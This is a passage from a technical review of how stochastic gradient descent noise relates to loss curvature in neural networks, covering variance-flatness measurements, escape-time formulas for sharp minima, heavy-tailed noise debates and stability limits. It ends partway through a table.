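If the formula holds, the excess loss divided by Tr H is η/(4B), so among networks with similar training loss, those trained with a larger η/B should have a smaller Tr H. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on fully connected four-layer networks that classified images of clothing. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch size from 25 to 1,000, trained for 300 epochs, and kept the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. As η/B increased, the largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm of H both fell, and validation accuracy rose. Networks with the same η/B but different batch sizes had similar accuracy.

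They also trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered either the learning rate or the batch size by a factor of five, and compared these with a constant learning rate. They tuned each schedule separately on validation data.

| Schedule | Largest eigenvalue of H | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.2% |
| Learning rate in steps | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.2% |
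| Batch size in steps | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.2% |
| Learning rate rising and falling gradually | 9.8 | 0.067 | 89.9% |

Varying the batch size worked as well as varying the learning rate, which supports the idea that both act through the noise scale. The stationary formula assumes a constant η/B, so it doesn't cover this comparison. Jastrzębski and colleagues say that all the varying schedules ended at a higher loss than the constant one, but the stepped learning rate schedule ended at a slightly lower loss.

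In another experiment, they replaced 25% or 50% of the labels in MNIST with random ones and trained networks until they had memorised at least 99.9% of the random labels. A larger η/B was again associated with better validation accuracy, and its correlation with the norm of the Hessian was −0.58.

In these results, a larger noise scale is consistently associated with lower curvature, but this is weak evidence for the formula. The experiments did not measure Tr H, so they could not check that the ratio of the loss to Tr H is η/(4B). The formula also describes only the spread around one minimum. It would still hold if a larger η/B raised the loss and left the curvature unchanged, so it can't explain why SGD ends up in a flatter minimum. Explaining that requires an account of how SGD moves from one minimum to another.

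The clothing networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. As a result, multiplying a layer's incoming weights by 10 leaves its output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 100. Larger learning rates tend to make such weights grow, which may explain some of the fall in curvature.

### Larger spread in sharper directions

The prediction of equal variance can be tested by recording the weights during training. Feng and Tu (2020) did this in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* for a small MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units. Once the loss was falling only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for 10 epochs. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along each.

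The weights drifted steadily along the direction of largest variance, which increased the gap between the output for the correct class and the outputs for the others. Along every other direction, they moved like a random walk. Excluding the drift, 35 of the 2,500 directions accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

Feng and Tu measured flatness by moving the weights both ways along each direction until the loss had risen by a factor of e, about 2.7. The flatness F is the distance between the two end points. They found that the variance of the weights was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴ for several learning rates and batch sizes. They also report an inverse relation for other networks, CIFAR-10 and the Adam optimiser.

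The loss along each direction closely followed L₀ exp(4z²/F²), where L₀ is the loss at the centre. The curvature at the centre is λ = 8L₀/F², so a variance proportional to F⁻⁴ is proportional to λ². A direction with 100 times the curvature of another would have 10,000 times the variance. If C were proportional to H, the two variances would be equal, and if the noise were equally strong in all directions, the steeper direction would have a hundredth of the variance of the flatter one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the greater variance in steeper directions counter-intuitive, because a flat valley would normally allow more movement.

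### Noise that grows faster than curvature

The most direct explanation is that C isn't proportional to H. If c is proportional to λ^α, the stationary variance is proportional to λ^(α−1). Zhang and colleagues measured exponents up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy, which would give a direction with 100 times the curvature about 6 times the variance. The variance would then increase with curvature, as observed, but far too slowly. A variance proportional to λ² would need α = 3, and the maximum in their theory is 2.

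*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse variance-flatness relation for networks that contain only matrix multiplications. Even with a single layer, the variance differs between directions unless the data are plentiful. This is probably because a model fitted to few examples fits those with unusual inputs more closely. The size of the residuals then depends on the inputs, so C is no longer proportional to H.

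Feng and Tu offer a different explanation, in which each batch has its own loss surface, with a minimum slightly displaced from that of the full loss. Their measurements of these surfaces imply that the noise variance c is proportional to F⁻², and therefore to λ, as in the usual proportionality of C and H. They obtain unequal weight variances because they leave out the pull back towards the minimum, arguing that at a low loss it takes so long to act that the weights behave like a free random walk, whose variance is proportional to c. Their theory thus predicts a variance proportional to λ, and they attribute the remaining gap to their approximations.

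*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) concludes that the weights generally don't reach a stationary state near a point of zero gradient, at least over the period observed. The loss confines them in sharp directions, but they keep spreading in nearly flat ones. The formula (η/B)c/(2λ), which assumes a stationary state, would then describe only the sharp directions.

### Noise that cancels within an epoch

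The SDE also assumes that the noise in each step is independent of the noise in earlier steps. Most training programs violate this assumption because they shuffle the data each epoch and use every example once. If the parameters stayed fixed for a whole epoch, the batch gradients would average exactly to g, so their noise would sum to zero. Kühn and Rosenow calculate that, with M batches per epoch, the noise in any two batches of the same epoch has a correlation of −1/(M − 1). For 1,000 batches this is only about −0.001, but it is enough to cancel the noise completely over the whole epoch.

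Steep directions are hardly affected, because the loss pulls the weights back long before the cancellation is complete. In a very flat direction there is almost no pull, and the random walk returns to its starting point at the end of every epoch. The average squared displacement k steps into the epoch is (η²c/B) × k(M − k)/M, and averaging over the epoch gives

Var(z) ≈ η²cM/(6B)

The curvature doesn't appear in this formula, so if c is proportional to λ, the weight variance is too. Sharper directions then have a larger spread, even though C is exactly proportional to H.

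The formulas for steep and flat directions give the same variance at λ = 3/(ηM). With momentum β, this crossover is at 3(1 − β)/(ηM). Below the crossover, the variance is the usual prediction multiplied by the ratio of λ to the crossover value.

In their LeNet experiment, Kühn and Rosenow measured step variances along the 5,000 steepest eigenvectors. The learning rate was 0.0007, the momentum was 0.9 and the number of batches was 1,000, which puts the crossover at a curvature of about 0.43. Only about 35 of the network's 137,000 directions have a higher curvature, so the prediction of equal variance applies only to those. At the low end of the measured range, where the curvature is about 0.005, the predicted variance is about 1% of that in the steep directions.

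The measured weight variances fitted this pattern. Below the crossover they grew as the curvature to the power 1.077, close to the predicted 1. For a ResNet with about 272,000 parameters, the exponent over the 400 steepest directions was 0.82. Kühn and Rosenow then repeated the LeNet analysis with batches drawn at random from the full dataset, so examples could recur within an epoch. The correlation between batches disappeared, and the variance stayed constant down to much lower curvatures. It still fell at the very lowest curvatures, which they attribute to a recording too short for the weights to reach their full spread. This control is good evidence that the sampling method, rather than a mismatch between C and H, caused most of the inequality.

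The effect also lowers the excess loss below (η/4B) Tr C, because that formula includes the contributions of the flat directions without any reduction. Kühn and Rosenow estimate that the loss from weight fluctuations in the 5,000 directions is 62% lower than it would be if the variances were equal.

The weights in Kühn and Rosenow's experiments never became fully stationary either. They kept drifting at a nearly constant speed, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift before calculating the variances. They warn that the drift changes speed over periods longer than 20 epochs, which could make the variance in flat directions larger than predicted.

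### How PCA exaggerates the relation

With epoch-based noise, the variance should grow at most in proportion to λ, but Feng and Tu found that it grows as λ². Part of the difference comes from their use of PCA. When thousands of weights are recorded for a limited time, some directions vary more than others by chance. PCA picks out these directions, so their measured variance is large.

Kühn and Rosenow simulated SGD in 2,500 dimensions, with the same curvature and the same noise in every direction. The simulation ran for 12,000 steps, about as many as in 10 epochs of training the MNIST network. PCA showed very unequal variances, but the variances in the original coordinates were equal, as expected.

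They then compared the two methods on the 450 weights in LeNet's first convolutional layer. The variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.02 along the eigenvectors of H, and to the power 1.54 along the PCA directions. The bias thus accounts for much of the excess over 1, but noise that grows faster than curvature could also contribute. The sign of Feng and Tu's relation is well supported for flat directions, but the power of −4 is probably too steep.

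None of this is strong evidence against C ∝ H, since LeNet's step variances were nearly proportional to curvature even though its weight variances were far from equal. Weight variances are a poor measure of C unless one knows how the noise is correlated over time.

### When the continuous description is valid

The SDE treats SGD's steps as infinitely small. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the stationary variance can be calculated without this approximation. One step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²c/B. Setting the variance after the step equal to the variance before it gives

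Var(z) = (η/B) c/(2λ) × 2/(2 − ηλ)

The last factor corrects for finite steps. It is close to 1 when ηλ is small, equals 2 at ηλ = 1 and grows without limit as ηλ approaches 2. Beyond 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves a general version of this result that doesn't require normally distributed noise.

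Thomas and colleagues give the matching formula for the loss when C and H share their eigenvectors:

average excess loss = (η/2B) Tr[(2I − ηH)⁻¹ C]

The loss now depends on the directions of the noise as well as its trace. In the two-curvature example, ηλ is 1 in the steep direction, so the correction is large. The excess loss is 0.050 for C = H and 0.038 for equal noise in both directions, whereas without the correction it would be 0.02525 in both cases. Noise in steep directions raises the loss more because the steps there overshoot. This probably explains why SGD was somewhat slower with curvature-shaped noise in the 20-dimensional test of Thomas and colleagues.

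The correction also limits the claim that only η/B matters. The table uses the same example, with C = H and η/B fixed at 0.01, while η and B both vary.

| η | B | Variance along the steep direction | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0053 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.19 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The SDE predicts the same variance, 0.005, in all three rows. Momentum also increases the spread, and at a small learning rate it multiplies both the variance and the excess loss by 1/(1 − β), a factor of 10 at the common value of β = 0.9.

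The question is harder for real networks, whose loss isn't quadratic. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, point out that existing proofs that an SDE approximates SGD need an unrealistically small learning rate. At such a rate, the noise makes no difference and SGD follows the same path as gradient descent on the full dataset. The proofs don't cover the learning rates at which SGD does better than gradient descent.

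Simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and its covariance at very many points, so Li and colleagues devised a method that needs less computation. At each step, they draw two batches and combine their gradients with weights of (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. The weights add up to 1, so the mean gradient is unchanged, but the noise covariance is l times larger. They also divide the learning rate by l, which keeps the strength of the noise over a given stretch of training time the same. With l = 1 this is ordinary SGD, and they prove that the process approaches the SDE as l increases.

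In common image-recognition settings, the accuracy curves hardly changed as l increased. Li and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, which reached 89.4% test accuracy, and with full gradients plus normally distributed noise of matching covariance, which reached 89.3%. Full gradients without noise reached 75.5%, though Li and colleagues attribute the sudden drop behind this figure to an interaction between normalisation and weight decay. The covariance of the noise thus seems to matter much more than the exact shape of its distribution.

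The approximation fails when both the learning rate and the batch size are large. For networks with normalisation layers, Li and colleagues compare SGD and the SDE after both have reached a steady state. They show that if the total variance of SGD's batch gradient is smaller than the squared length of its mean gradient, then at least one of the average squared sizes of the weights, the mean gradient and the noise must differ between SGD and the SDE by more than a factor of √2. This is because each finite step along the mean gradient slightly lengthens the weight vector, which does not happen in the SDE.

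In the quadratic case, the same ratio equals (2 − ηλ)/(ηλ) in a single direction at the steady state. It falls below 1 when ηλ exceeds 1, which is also when the correction factor exceeds 2. A larger batch reduces the noise but not the mean gradient, so increasing η and B together eventually violates the condition. Li and colleagues used training runs with smaller batches to predict that this would happen for a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 1,024. At that batch size, the simulated SDE did follow a different accuracy curve from SGD.

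Their experiments compare accuracy, not weight positions, so they don't confirm the stationary variances. Performance was also almost the same with data shuffled each epoch as with batches drawn with replacement. The cancellation that Kühn and Rosenow measured changes how far the weights spread in flat directions but apparently has little effect on accuracy in these settings.

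## Escape from sharp minima

Theorists usually explain why SGD ends in flat minima by arguing that gradient noise drives the parameters out of sharp minima much sooner than out of flat ones. Zhu et al. argue for this by analyzing how fast the loss rises when SGD starts exactly at a minimum. Xie et al. and Mori et al. instead calculate how long SGD takes to cross the barrier between two minima.

### The first steps away from a minimum

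At a minimum the mean gradient is zero, so an SGD step consists of noise alone, with covariance η²C/B. A displacement δ raises the loss by ½δᵀHδ. Averaging over the noise gives

average rise in one step = (η²/2B) Tr(HC)

In continuous time, the loss initially rises at a rate of (η/2B) Tr(HC). Zhu and colleagues therefore use Tr(HC) to indicate how efficiently the noise pushes SGD out of a minimum. In the eigenbasis of H, Tr(HC) is the sum over all directions of the curvature times the noise variance.

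For a fixed total noise Tr C, the indicator Tr(HC) is largest when all the noise lies along the steepest direction, and its maximum is λ₁ Tr C. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a total noise of 10.1, the maximum is 101. Noise with C = H gives 100.01, while isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, gives 51.0.

The gap grows with the number of parameters d, because isotropic noise gives Tr(HC) = (Tr C)(Tr H)/d. Most directions in a large network are nearly flat, and variance in a flat direction hardly raises the loss. If the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 10 and 4,000 of 0.01, 99.75% of the variance of isotropic noise is in the flat directions, and Tr(HC) is about 205 times larger for noise with C = H than for isotropic noise with the same total variance.

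Zhu and colleagues prove a general version. If all but a few eigenvalues of H are smaller than λ₁/d^p for some p above ½, and the noise meets their condition on the steepest direction with constant a, the advantage over isotropic noise is of order a·d^(2p−1). This can hold only for p up to 1, since the advantage never exceeds d. They also trained networks with 32, 128 and 512 hidden units on 1,000 points in the plane, and the advantage grew with width.

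The indicator depends on only one number derived from C and H, so it requires a much weaker condition than C ≈ H. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compare Tr(UG) with 2L‖G‖_F², its value under the loss-weighted formula for squared error. They prove that the ratio of the two is close to 1 for linear models of any size with normally distributed inputs, and that it stays within fixed limits for a two-layer network if the slope of the activation function is never close to zero. In experiments with about 20 training examples, the ratio was also close to 1 for a four-layer linear network and a two-layer network with standard piecewise-linear units. Wang and Wu consider the formula inaccurate for the full matrix, but their results support using it in the indicator.

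*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) analyzes how SGD noise changes the loss and points out that the assumption about the noise also determines which measure of sharpness matters. If the noise is isotropic, the measure is proportional to Tr H. If C is proportional to H, it is proportional to ‖H‖_F², and the loss-weighted formula adds a factor of 2L.

### The advantage fades inside a bowl

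If the loss is exactly quadratic, the rise at any time t, not just at the start, is

average excess loss = (η/4B) Tr[(I − e^(−2Ht)) C]

As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the excess loss approaches the stationary value, (η/4B) Tr C, which doesn't depend on the direction of the noise. The table shows the two-curvature example with η = 0.01 and B = 1.

| Steps | Excess loss, C = H | Excess loss, isotropic noise |
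|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01581 | 0.00811 |
| 100 | 0.02505 | 0.01491 |
| 1,000 | 0.02522 | 0.02354 |
| 5,000 | 0.02525 | 0.02525 |

The advantage lasts until noise has fully built up in the flat directions. In a network with many nearly flat directions, this can take longer than the entire training run, so the fact that the advantage is temporary isn't a serious objection by itself.

The bigger problem is that the average loss can rise without an escape, as in a quadratic bowl, which has no other valley to escape to. Zhu and colleagues relate the average rise to escape through Markov's inequality, by which the probability that the loss rises by at least some amount is at most the average rise divided by that amount. This is only an upper limit on the probability of escape, so a small indicator makes escape unlikely within a short time, but a large one doesn't guarantee it.

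### Seven kinds of noise on clothing images

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the noise matters in a real network, their 11,330-parameter classifier of 1,200 partly mislabelled clothing images. They first trained it with full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until the training loss was nearly zero and the training accuracy was 100%. From that point they compared ordinary SGD, with batches of 20, to full-batch descent with artificial, normally distributed noise, always using a learning rate of 0.07.

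| Noise | Left the sharp minimum? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | Yes |
| Only along the steepest eigenvector of H | Yes |
| Along the 20 leading eigenvectors of H | Yes |
| Along the 20 leading eigenvectors of C | Yes |
| Isotropic, with the same total variance as SGD | No |
| Isotropic, with the strength tuned for the best result | No |
| The variance of SGD noise for each weight, without correlations between weights | No |

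Sharpness here is the average rise in loss after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. For small rises, this is 0.00005 Tr H. The runs that left the minimum reached flatter regions and better test accuracy. Noise in a single direction was enough to escape, so the result depends on noise along steep directions and not on C being proportional to H. The method in the last row failed even though it used the correct variance for every weight, because the steep directions combine many weights, and without the correlations between weights, little of the noise falls along them.

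Zhu and colleagues got consistent results with larger networks when they repeated the comparison between SGD, isotropic noise and uncorrelated noise with VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 images of house numbers. Computing the eigenvectors of H or C was impractical for networks of this size.

The changes in sharpness and accuracy in these experiments show that SGD moved to a flatter region, but not whether it crossed a barrier or drifted along a connected valley. Zhu and colleagues also found that Tr(HC) fell by a factor of about ten million during SGD training, and they infer that SGD had reached minima that are almost impossible to leave. Part of that fall probably came from a better fit to the training data, which shrinks C.

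### Kramers' formula and the exponential preference

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle shaken by heat takes to leave an energy well. The same calculation applies to a parameter in a valley of the loss. Suppose that the valley has its minimum at a and that the lowest point on its rim is b, a saddle. Let ΔL = L(b) − L(a) be the barrier height, and let λ_a and λ_b be the curvatures at the two points along the escape route, where λ_b is negative. With isotropic noise of constant strength D, the equation of motion in one dimension is

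dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D) dW

If the particle stays in the valley long enough to settle, the probability of finding it near a given point is proportional to e^(−L/D). It is therefore less likely to be at the top of the barrier than at the bottom of the valley, by a factor of e^(−ΔL/D). Kramers' formula for the escape rate is

rate = (√(λ_a|λ_b|)/2π) e^(−ΔL/D)

Curvature appears only in the factor at the front. If two valleys have the same barrier height and the same λ_b, but one is four times as sharp, the particle escapes from the sharper one only twice as fast.

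Xie and colleagues replace the constant D with the noise of SGD. If C = H, the strength of the noise along a direction with curvature λ is ηλ/(2B), so sharper directions are noisier. The exponent ΔL/D then becomes a sum over the climb, in which each small rise in loss counts for less where the noise is stronger. They approximate the curvature by λ_a over a share s of the climb and by |λ_b| over the rest. The mean escape time, measured as the number of steps times η, is

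τ = (2π/|λ_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/λ_a + (1 − s)/|λ_b|)]

The curvature λ_a of the valley is now inside the exponential. With ΔL = 1, η/B = 0.01, λ_b = −10 and s = ½, the exponent is 15 for a valley with curvature 20 and 30 for one with curvature 5. SGD therefore takes about 3.3 million times as long to leave the flatter valley as the sharper one. Under isotropic noise, it would take twice as long.

The formula assumes that the loss is close to quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, that SGD settles into a stable spread inside the valley before it leaves, and that the noise is weak compared with the barrier. It also assumes that the escape follows one most probable path, which runs along an eigenvector of H and through the saddle. These conditions are standard for Kramers' problem, but C = H is an additional assumption. It can't hold at the saddle, where H has a negative eigenvalue, so Xie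 and colleagues replace each negative eigenvalue with its absolute value there. The likelihood argument doesn't justify this replacement, which determines the (1 − s)/|λ_b| part of the exponent.

They tested the formula on a standard ten-dimensional function with many minima and on small fully connected networks trained on four datasets, repeating each escape 100 times. To vary the sharpness k, they replaced the loss f(θ) with f(√k θ), which multiplies every curvature by k. The logarithm of the escape time was linear in B, 1/η and 1/k.

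Varying the sharpness in this way repeats the test of the learning rate. The rescaling multiplies each per-example gradient by √k, so it multiplies C by k, as it does H, whatever the relation between C and H was before. In terms of √k θ, the rescaled run is ordinary SGD on the original loss with learning rate kη. The claim about SGD concerns different valleys of the same loss, which this test doesn't compare.

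### Noise that depends on the loss

The loss-weighted formula for squared error, C ≈ 2LH, changes the result because the noise gets stronger as SGD climbs. The strength of the noise along the escape direction is now ηLλ_a/B. Adding up dL/D from the minimum to the saddle gives

(B/ηλ_a) ln(L(b)/L(a))

and the exponential of this is a power of the ratio L(b)/L(a). Mori and colleagues make the argument rigorous in many dimensions by measuring time with a clock that runs at a speed proportional to L. On this clock, SGD becomes a process with constant noise on the logarithm of the loss. Their escape rate is

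rate ≈ (√(λ_a|λ_b|)/2π) [L(b)/L(a)]^−(B/(ηλ_a) + 1 − n/2)

where n is the number of large eigenvalues of H at the minimum, which they call its effective dimension. They assume, like Xie and colleagues, that SGD settles in the valley and leaves along one most probable path. They also assume that all other eigenvalues are close to zero, that the leading eigenvectors don't change within the valley, and that SGD moves only in the directions of those eigenvectors. The formula describes the limit of small η/B.

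The rate follows a power law in the loss, but it still depends exponentially on curvature because 1/λ_a is in the exponent. The table uses the same two valleys as before, with a loss of 1 at each minimum and 2 at the saddle.

| Noise | Main factor in the escape time | Escape time, curvature 5 relative to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, constant | exp(ΔL/D) | 2 |
| C = H | exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/λ_a + (1 − s)/\|λ_b\|)] | 3.3 million |
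| C = 2LH | [L(b)/L(a)]^(B/(ηλ_a) + 1 − n/2) | 66,000 |

The two noise models for SGD disagree most about minima with a low loss. When n = 2, the last two terms of the power law's exponent cancel. For a barrier height of 0.1 and B/(ηλ_a) = 5, the main factor in the power law is then 2⁵ = 32 if the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but 11⁵, about 161,000, if it rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The formula based on C = H gives the same escape time in both cases. At a minimum with zero loss, squared-error SGD has no noise and can never leave. The power law reproduces this, but the C = H formula predicts a finite escape time.

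*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) also finds, in a one-dimensional analysis, that the escape time is a polynomial in the barrier height when the noise increases with the loss. Wu, Wang and Su describe the mechanism as a feedback loop in which a noisy step to a higher loss makes the next step noisier, so the loss can grow exponentially. If the noise has a fixed upper limit and the learning rate is below 2/λ₁, the average loss grows at most linearly.

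The effective dimension n appears in the exponent because there is more room far from the minimum when SGD can move in more directions. Mori and colleagues conclude that a minimum is stable only if n < 2(B/(ηλ_a) + 1), so n must be below 12 for the valley with curvature 20. This conclusion goes beyond the formula's range, since the limit on n becomes infinite as η/B goes to zero.

Their experiments test the power law but not the crossing of a barrier. They measured how long SGD took to raise the loss above a chosen multiple of its value at the minimum. In linear regression, the times followed the predicted powers as the number of dimensions varied. They also pre-trained a network with ten hidden units on 10,000 MNIST images until the loss levelled off at about 0.035, then continued with batches of 10. The times again followed a power law. When they set λ_a to 95.6, the largest eigenvalue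 of H, the slopes matched the theory for n = 9. They chose 9 to fit the data, although the spectrum gave an independent estimate of about 10.

### Normal or heavy-tailed noise

Both formulas treat gradient noise as normally distributed. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argue instead that it has heavy tails, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. They model the noise with a family of distributions whose tail index α is at most 2. The normal distribution has α = 2, and all the others have infinite variance. If the variance were infinite, C would be undefined and could not be compared with H.

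Heavy tails would also change how SGD escapes minima. Under normal noise, the continuous path has to climb the barrier, so the escape time depends mainly on the barrier's height. With α < 2, the path makes occasional jumps and can leave without climbing. The escape time then depends on the valley's width instead of the barrier's height, so SGD would stay longer in wide valleys even if C and H were unrelated. Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α for fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets and found heavy tails in every case. Larger batches made little difference. The longer version, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), repeats this result.

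Xie and colleagues object that this estimate pools the noise of all the parameters as if it came from a single distribution. If the parameters have different noise variances, the pooled noise can be heavy-tailed even if each parameter's noise is normal. For example, suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 99% of the parameters and 10 for the other 1%. About 0.6% of the pooled values are then more than five overall standard deviations from zero, roughly 10,000 times as many as for a normal distribution. When Xie and colleagues measured the noise across batches instead of across parameters, it looked close to normal for batch sizes above 16.

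Infinite variance is also impossible for a fixed training set at fixed parameters, because a batch gradient has only finitely many possible values. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) makes a related point about images, whose pixel values are bounded. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found no heavy tails in randomly initialised networks on its image tasks and had to add them artificially for its experiments.

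Still, noise with finite variance isn't necessarily normal. Panigrahi and colleagues tested for normality in 2019 and found that the noise was approximately normal early in training for batches above 256, but not in general. Normal noise can also lead to heavy-tailed weights. Mori and colleagues find that when the noise follows the loss-weighted formula, the probability of a parameter value falls only as a power of the loss there, so the weights move far from the minimum more often than under constant noise.

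### Does only the covariance matter?

If the covariance determines what SGD learns, the dispute about tails matters less. In *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019) write the noise as a sum of all the per-example gradients, each multiplied by a random weight. In ordinary SGD, the weights depend on which examples are in the batch. Replacing them with other random weights that have the same covariance changes the distribution of the noise but not its covariance C.

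They tried normally distributed weights and weights that include or exclude each example independently. Both gave test accuracy similar to SGD's on clothing images, house numbers and CIFAR-10. For linear regression, they also prove an upper bound on the test error that depends on the covariance of the weights but not on the rest of their distribution. These results agree with the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li, Malladi and Arora, in which SGD and normally distributed noise reached nearly the same accuracy.

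Weighting each example's gradient by an independent random number reproduces SGD's accuracy, but adding independent noise to each parameter doesn't, as Zhu and colleagues found. The per-example gradients evidently carry the structure that matters. These experiments measured accuracy, not escape times, so they don't show that the escape formulas are right. Wu, Hu and colleagues doubt that explicit escape happens late in training, because the loss and accuracy don't jump after SGD has reached a minimum.

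### Does training last long enough?

An exponential preference for flat valleys has no effect if SGD never leaves the sharp ones. In the example with η/B = 0.01, the C = H formula gives an escape time of about 2 million for the sharp valley, or 20 million steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Doubling η/B to 0.02 reduces this to about 11,000 steps, while escaping the flat valley takes about 20 million. A training run of 100,000 steps would then probably leave the sharp valley and stay in the flat one. At η/B = 0.01, it would stay in whichever valley it started in.

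Xie and colleagues use this dependence to explain why large batches lead to sharper minima. Escape time grows exponentially with B/η, so large-batch training ends long before SGD can explore many valleys. This also limits their claim about small batches, because SGD shows its long-run preference for flat minima only if it has time to cross between valleys repeatedly.

Escape could take much longer in high dimensions. Şimşekli and colleagues cite results showing that, with isotropic Gaussian noise, the time to escape a local minimum grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) derives a similar result for noise of fixed strength. Stronger noise speeds up escape but makes SGD less likely to finish near the best minimum. If the noise is weak enough for SGD to finish there, the escape time is exponential in the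 number of parameters, with an exponent proportional to the barrier height.

This objection is weaker when the noise is shaped by the curvature, because such noise hardly moves the parameters in flat directions. The effective number of dimensions is then the number of steep directions, which is small. The number of parameters doesn't appear directly in the formula of Xie and colleagues, and only n appears in that of Mori and colleagues.

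### Are there barriers between minima?

Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that paths of nearly constant loss connect the minima of deep networks. If so, SGD could move from a sharp region to a flat one without crossing a loss barrier. Xie and colleagues reply that other paths between the same minima have high saddles, and that their theory describes those paths. They argue that SGD barely moves along the flat paths because directions without curvature have almost no noise. This argument depends on C matching H in the flat directions, where researchers have tested the match least.

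*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found barriers on the paths between the end points of separate MNIST training runs that started from the same initial weights. However, a barrier on one path doesn't rule out a curved path around it.

Noise may not be necessary for escape. In a one-parameter example, Schmid and Murray show that gradient descent without batch noise converges to a sharp local minimum when the learning rate is small, but escapes to a broader and lower one when the rate is larger.

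### A choice that freezes early

Yang and colleagues propose that the valley SGD ends up in is determined early in training, while the barriers between valleys are still low. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST using SGD with η = 0.05 and B = 50. At many points during the run, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy settled into the valley where it branched off.

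Copies that branched off later reached flatter solutions with lower test loss, up to a certain point in training. Yang and colleagues measured flatness from the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of H. They compared the sets of test images that two copies misclassified to judge whether the copies had ended in the same valley. They defined the freezing time as the earliest time after which all the copies made similar mistakes. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

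They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. At larger η/B, the freezing time, measured as steps times η, was longer and the final solutions were flatter. Test accuracy hardly changed on this easy task, although the best of the 20 runs improved.

The branching experiment doesn't prove that SGD crossed barriers. Early in training the parameters may still be on a slope above several valleys, where a small push could decide which one they enter. Two copies could make different mistakes in either case. Rescaling the layers of such a network can also change its flatness without changing its outputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why flatness rose while the copies were training, but argue that it affects all copies similarly and so can't explain the differences between them.

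To explain the freezing, they use a model with one sharp and one flat valley of equal depth, and noise proportional to H. During training, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them grows. At any fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the model's bias toward the flat valley. The formula of Xie and colleagues has the same property. In the earlier example, doubling η/B reduces the ratio of the escape times from 3.3 million to about 1,800. This seems to conflict with the result that the networks trained with stronger noise ended in flatter regions.

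Stronger noise keeps SGD moving between the valleys for longer, so it freezes into one of them later, when the barrier is higher and the preference for the flat valley is stronger. If ρ is the flatness of the flat valley divided by that of the sharp one, the odds of ending in the flat valley are proportional to the noise strength raised to the power (ρ − 1)/2. With ρ = 2, four times as much noise doubles the odds. This dependence is much weaker than the exponential one in the escape-time formulas, because the later freezing almost cancels the direct effect of the noise.

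Early freezing answers the objection about training time and agrees with Şimşekli and colleagues' remark that SGD seems to cross barriers only at the very start of training. But it means that SGD settles into a valley when the usual argument for C ≈ H doesn't apply. The gradients are still large then, and in the networks of Thomas and colleagues C and H became aligned only after training had begun. Yang and colleagues reply that their model only needs noise to increase with curvature, and that other increasing relations gave the same qualitative behaviour in simulations.

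## Stability limits and drift among connected minima

SGD can also reach flatter minima without crossing a barrier. If the loss curves too steeply at a minimum for the chosen learning rate and batch size, SGD can't stay there, however high the surrounding barrier is. This stability limit requires only a weak form of alignment between C and H. If many minima form a connected surface, gradient noise can also push the parameters slowly along it. This drift leads to flat minima if C is the same multiple of H everywhere on the surface; otherwise, it can lead to sharp ones.

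### Stability in one dimension

Suppose a model has one parameter and fits every training example exactly at θ = 0, where example i has the loss ½hᵢθ². All the per-example gradients are zero at the minimum, so SGD has no noise there. After a small displacement z, however, a batch whose average curvature is h_B moves the parameter to (1 − ηh_B)z. Averaged over random batches, one step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by

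E[(1 − ηh_B)²] = (1 − ηH)² + η² Var(h)/B

where H is the average curvature and Var(h) is its variance across examples. The first term is the factor for full-batch gradient descent. The second comes from the differences between examples, and it can make a minimum unstable for SGD even though gradient descent would settle there. If the total exceeds 1, the average squared distance grows exponentially.

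Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, and one training example in ten has curvature 10 while the rest have curvature 0, so that H = 1 and Var(h) = 9.

| Batch size | Factor per step |
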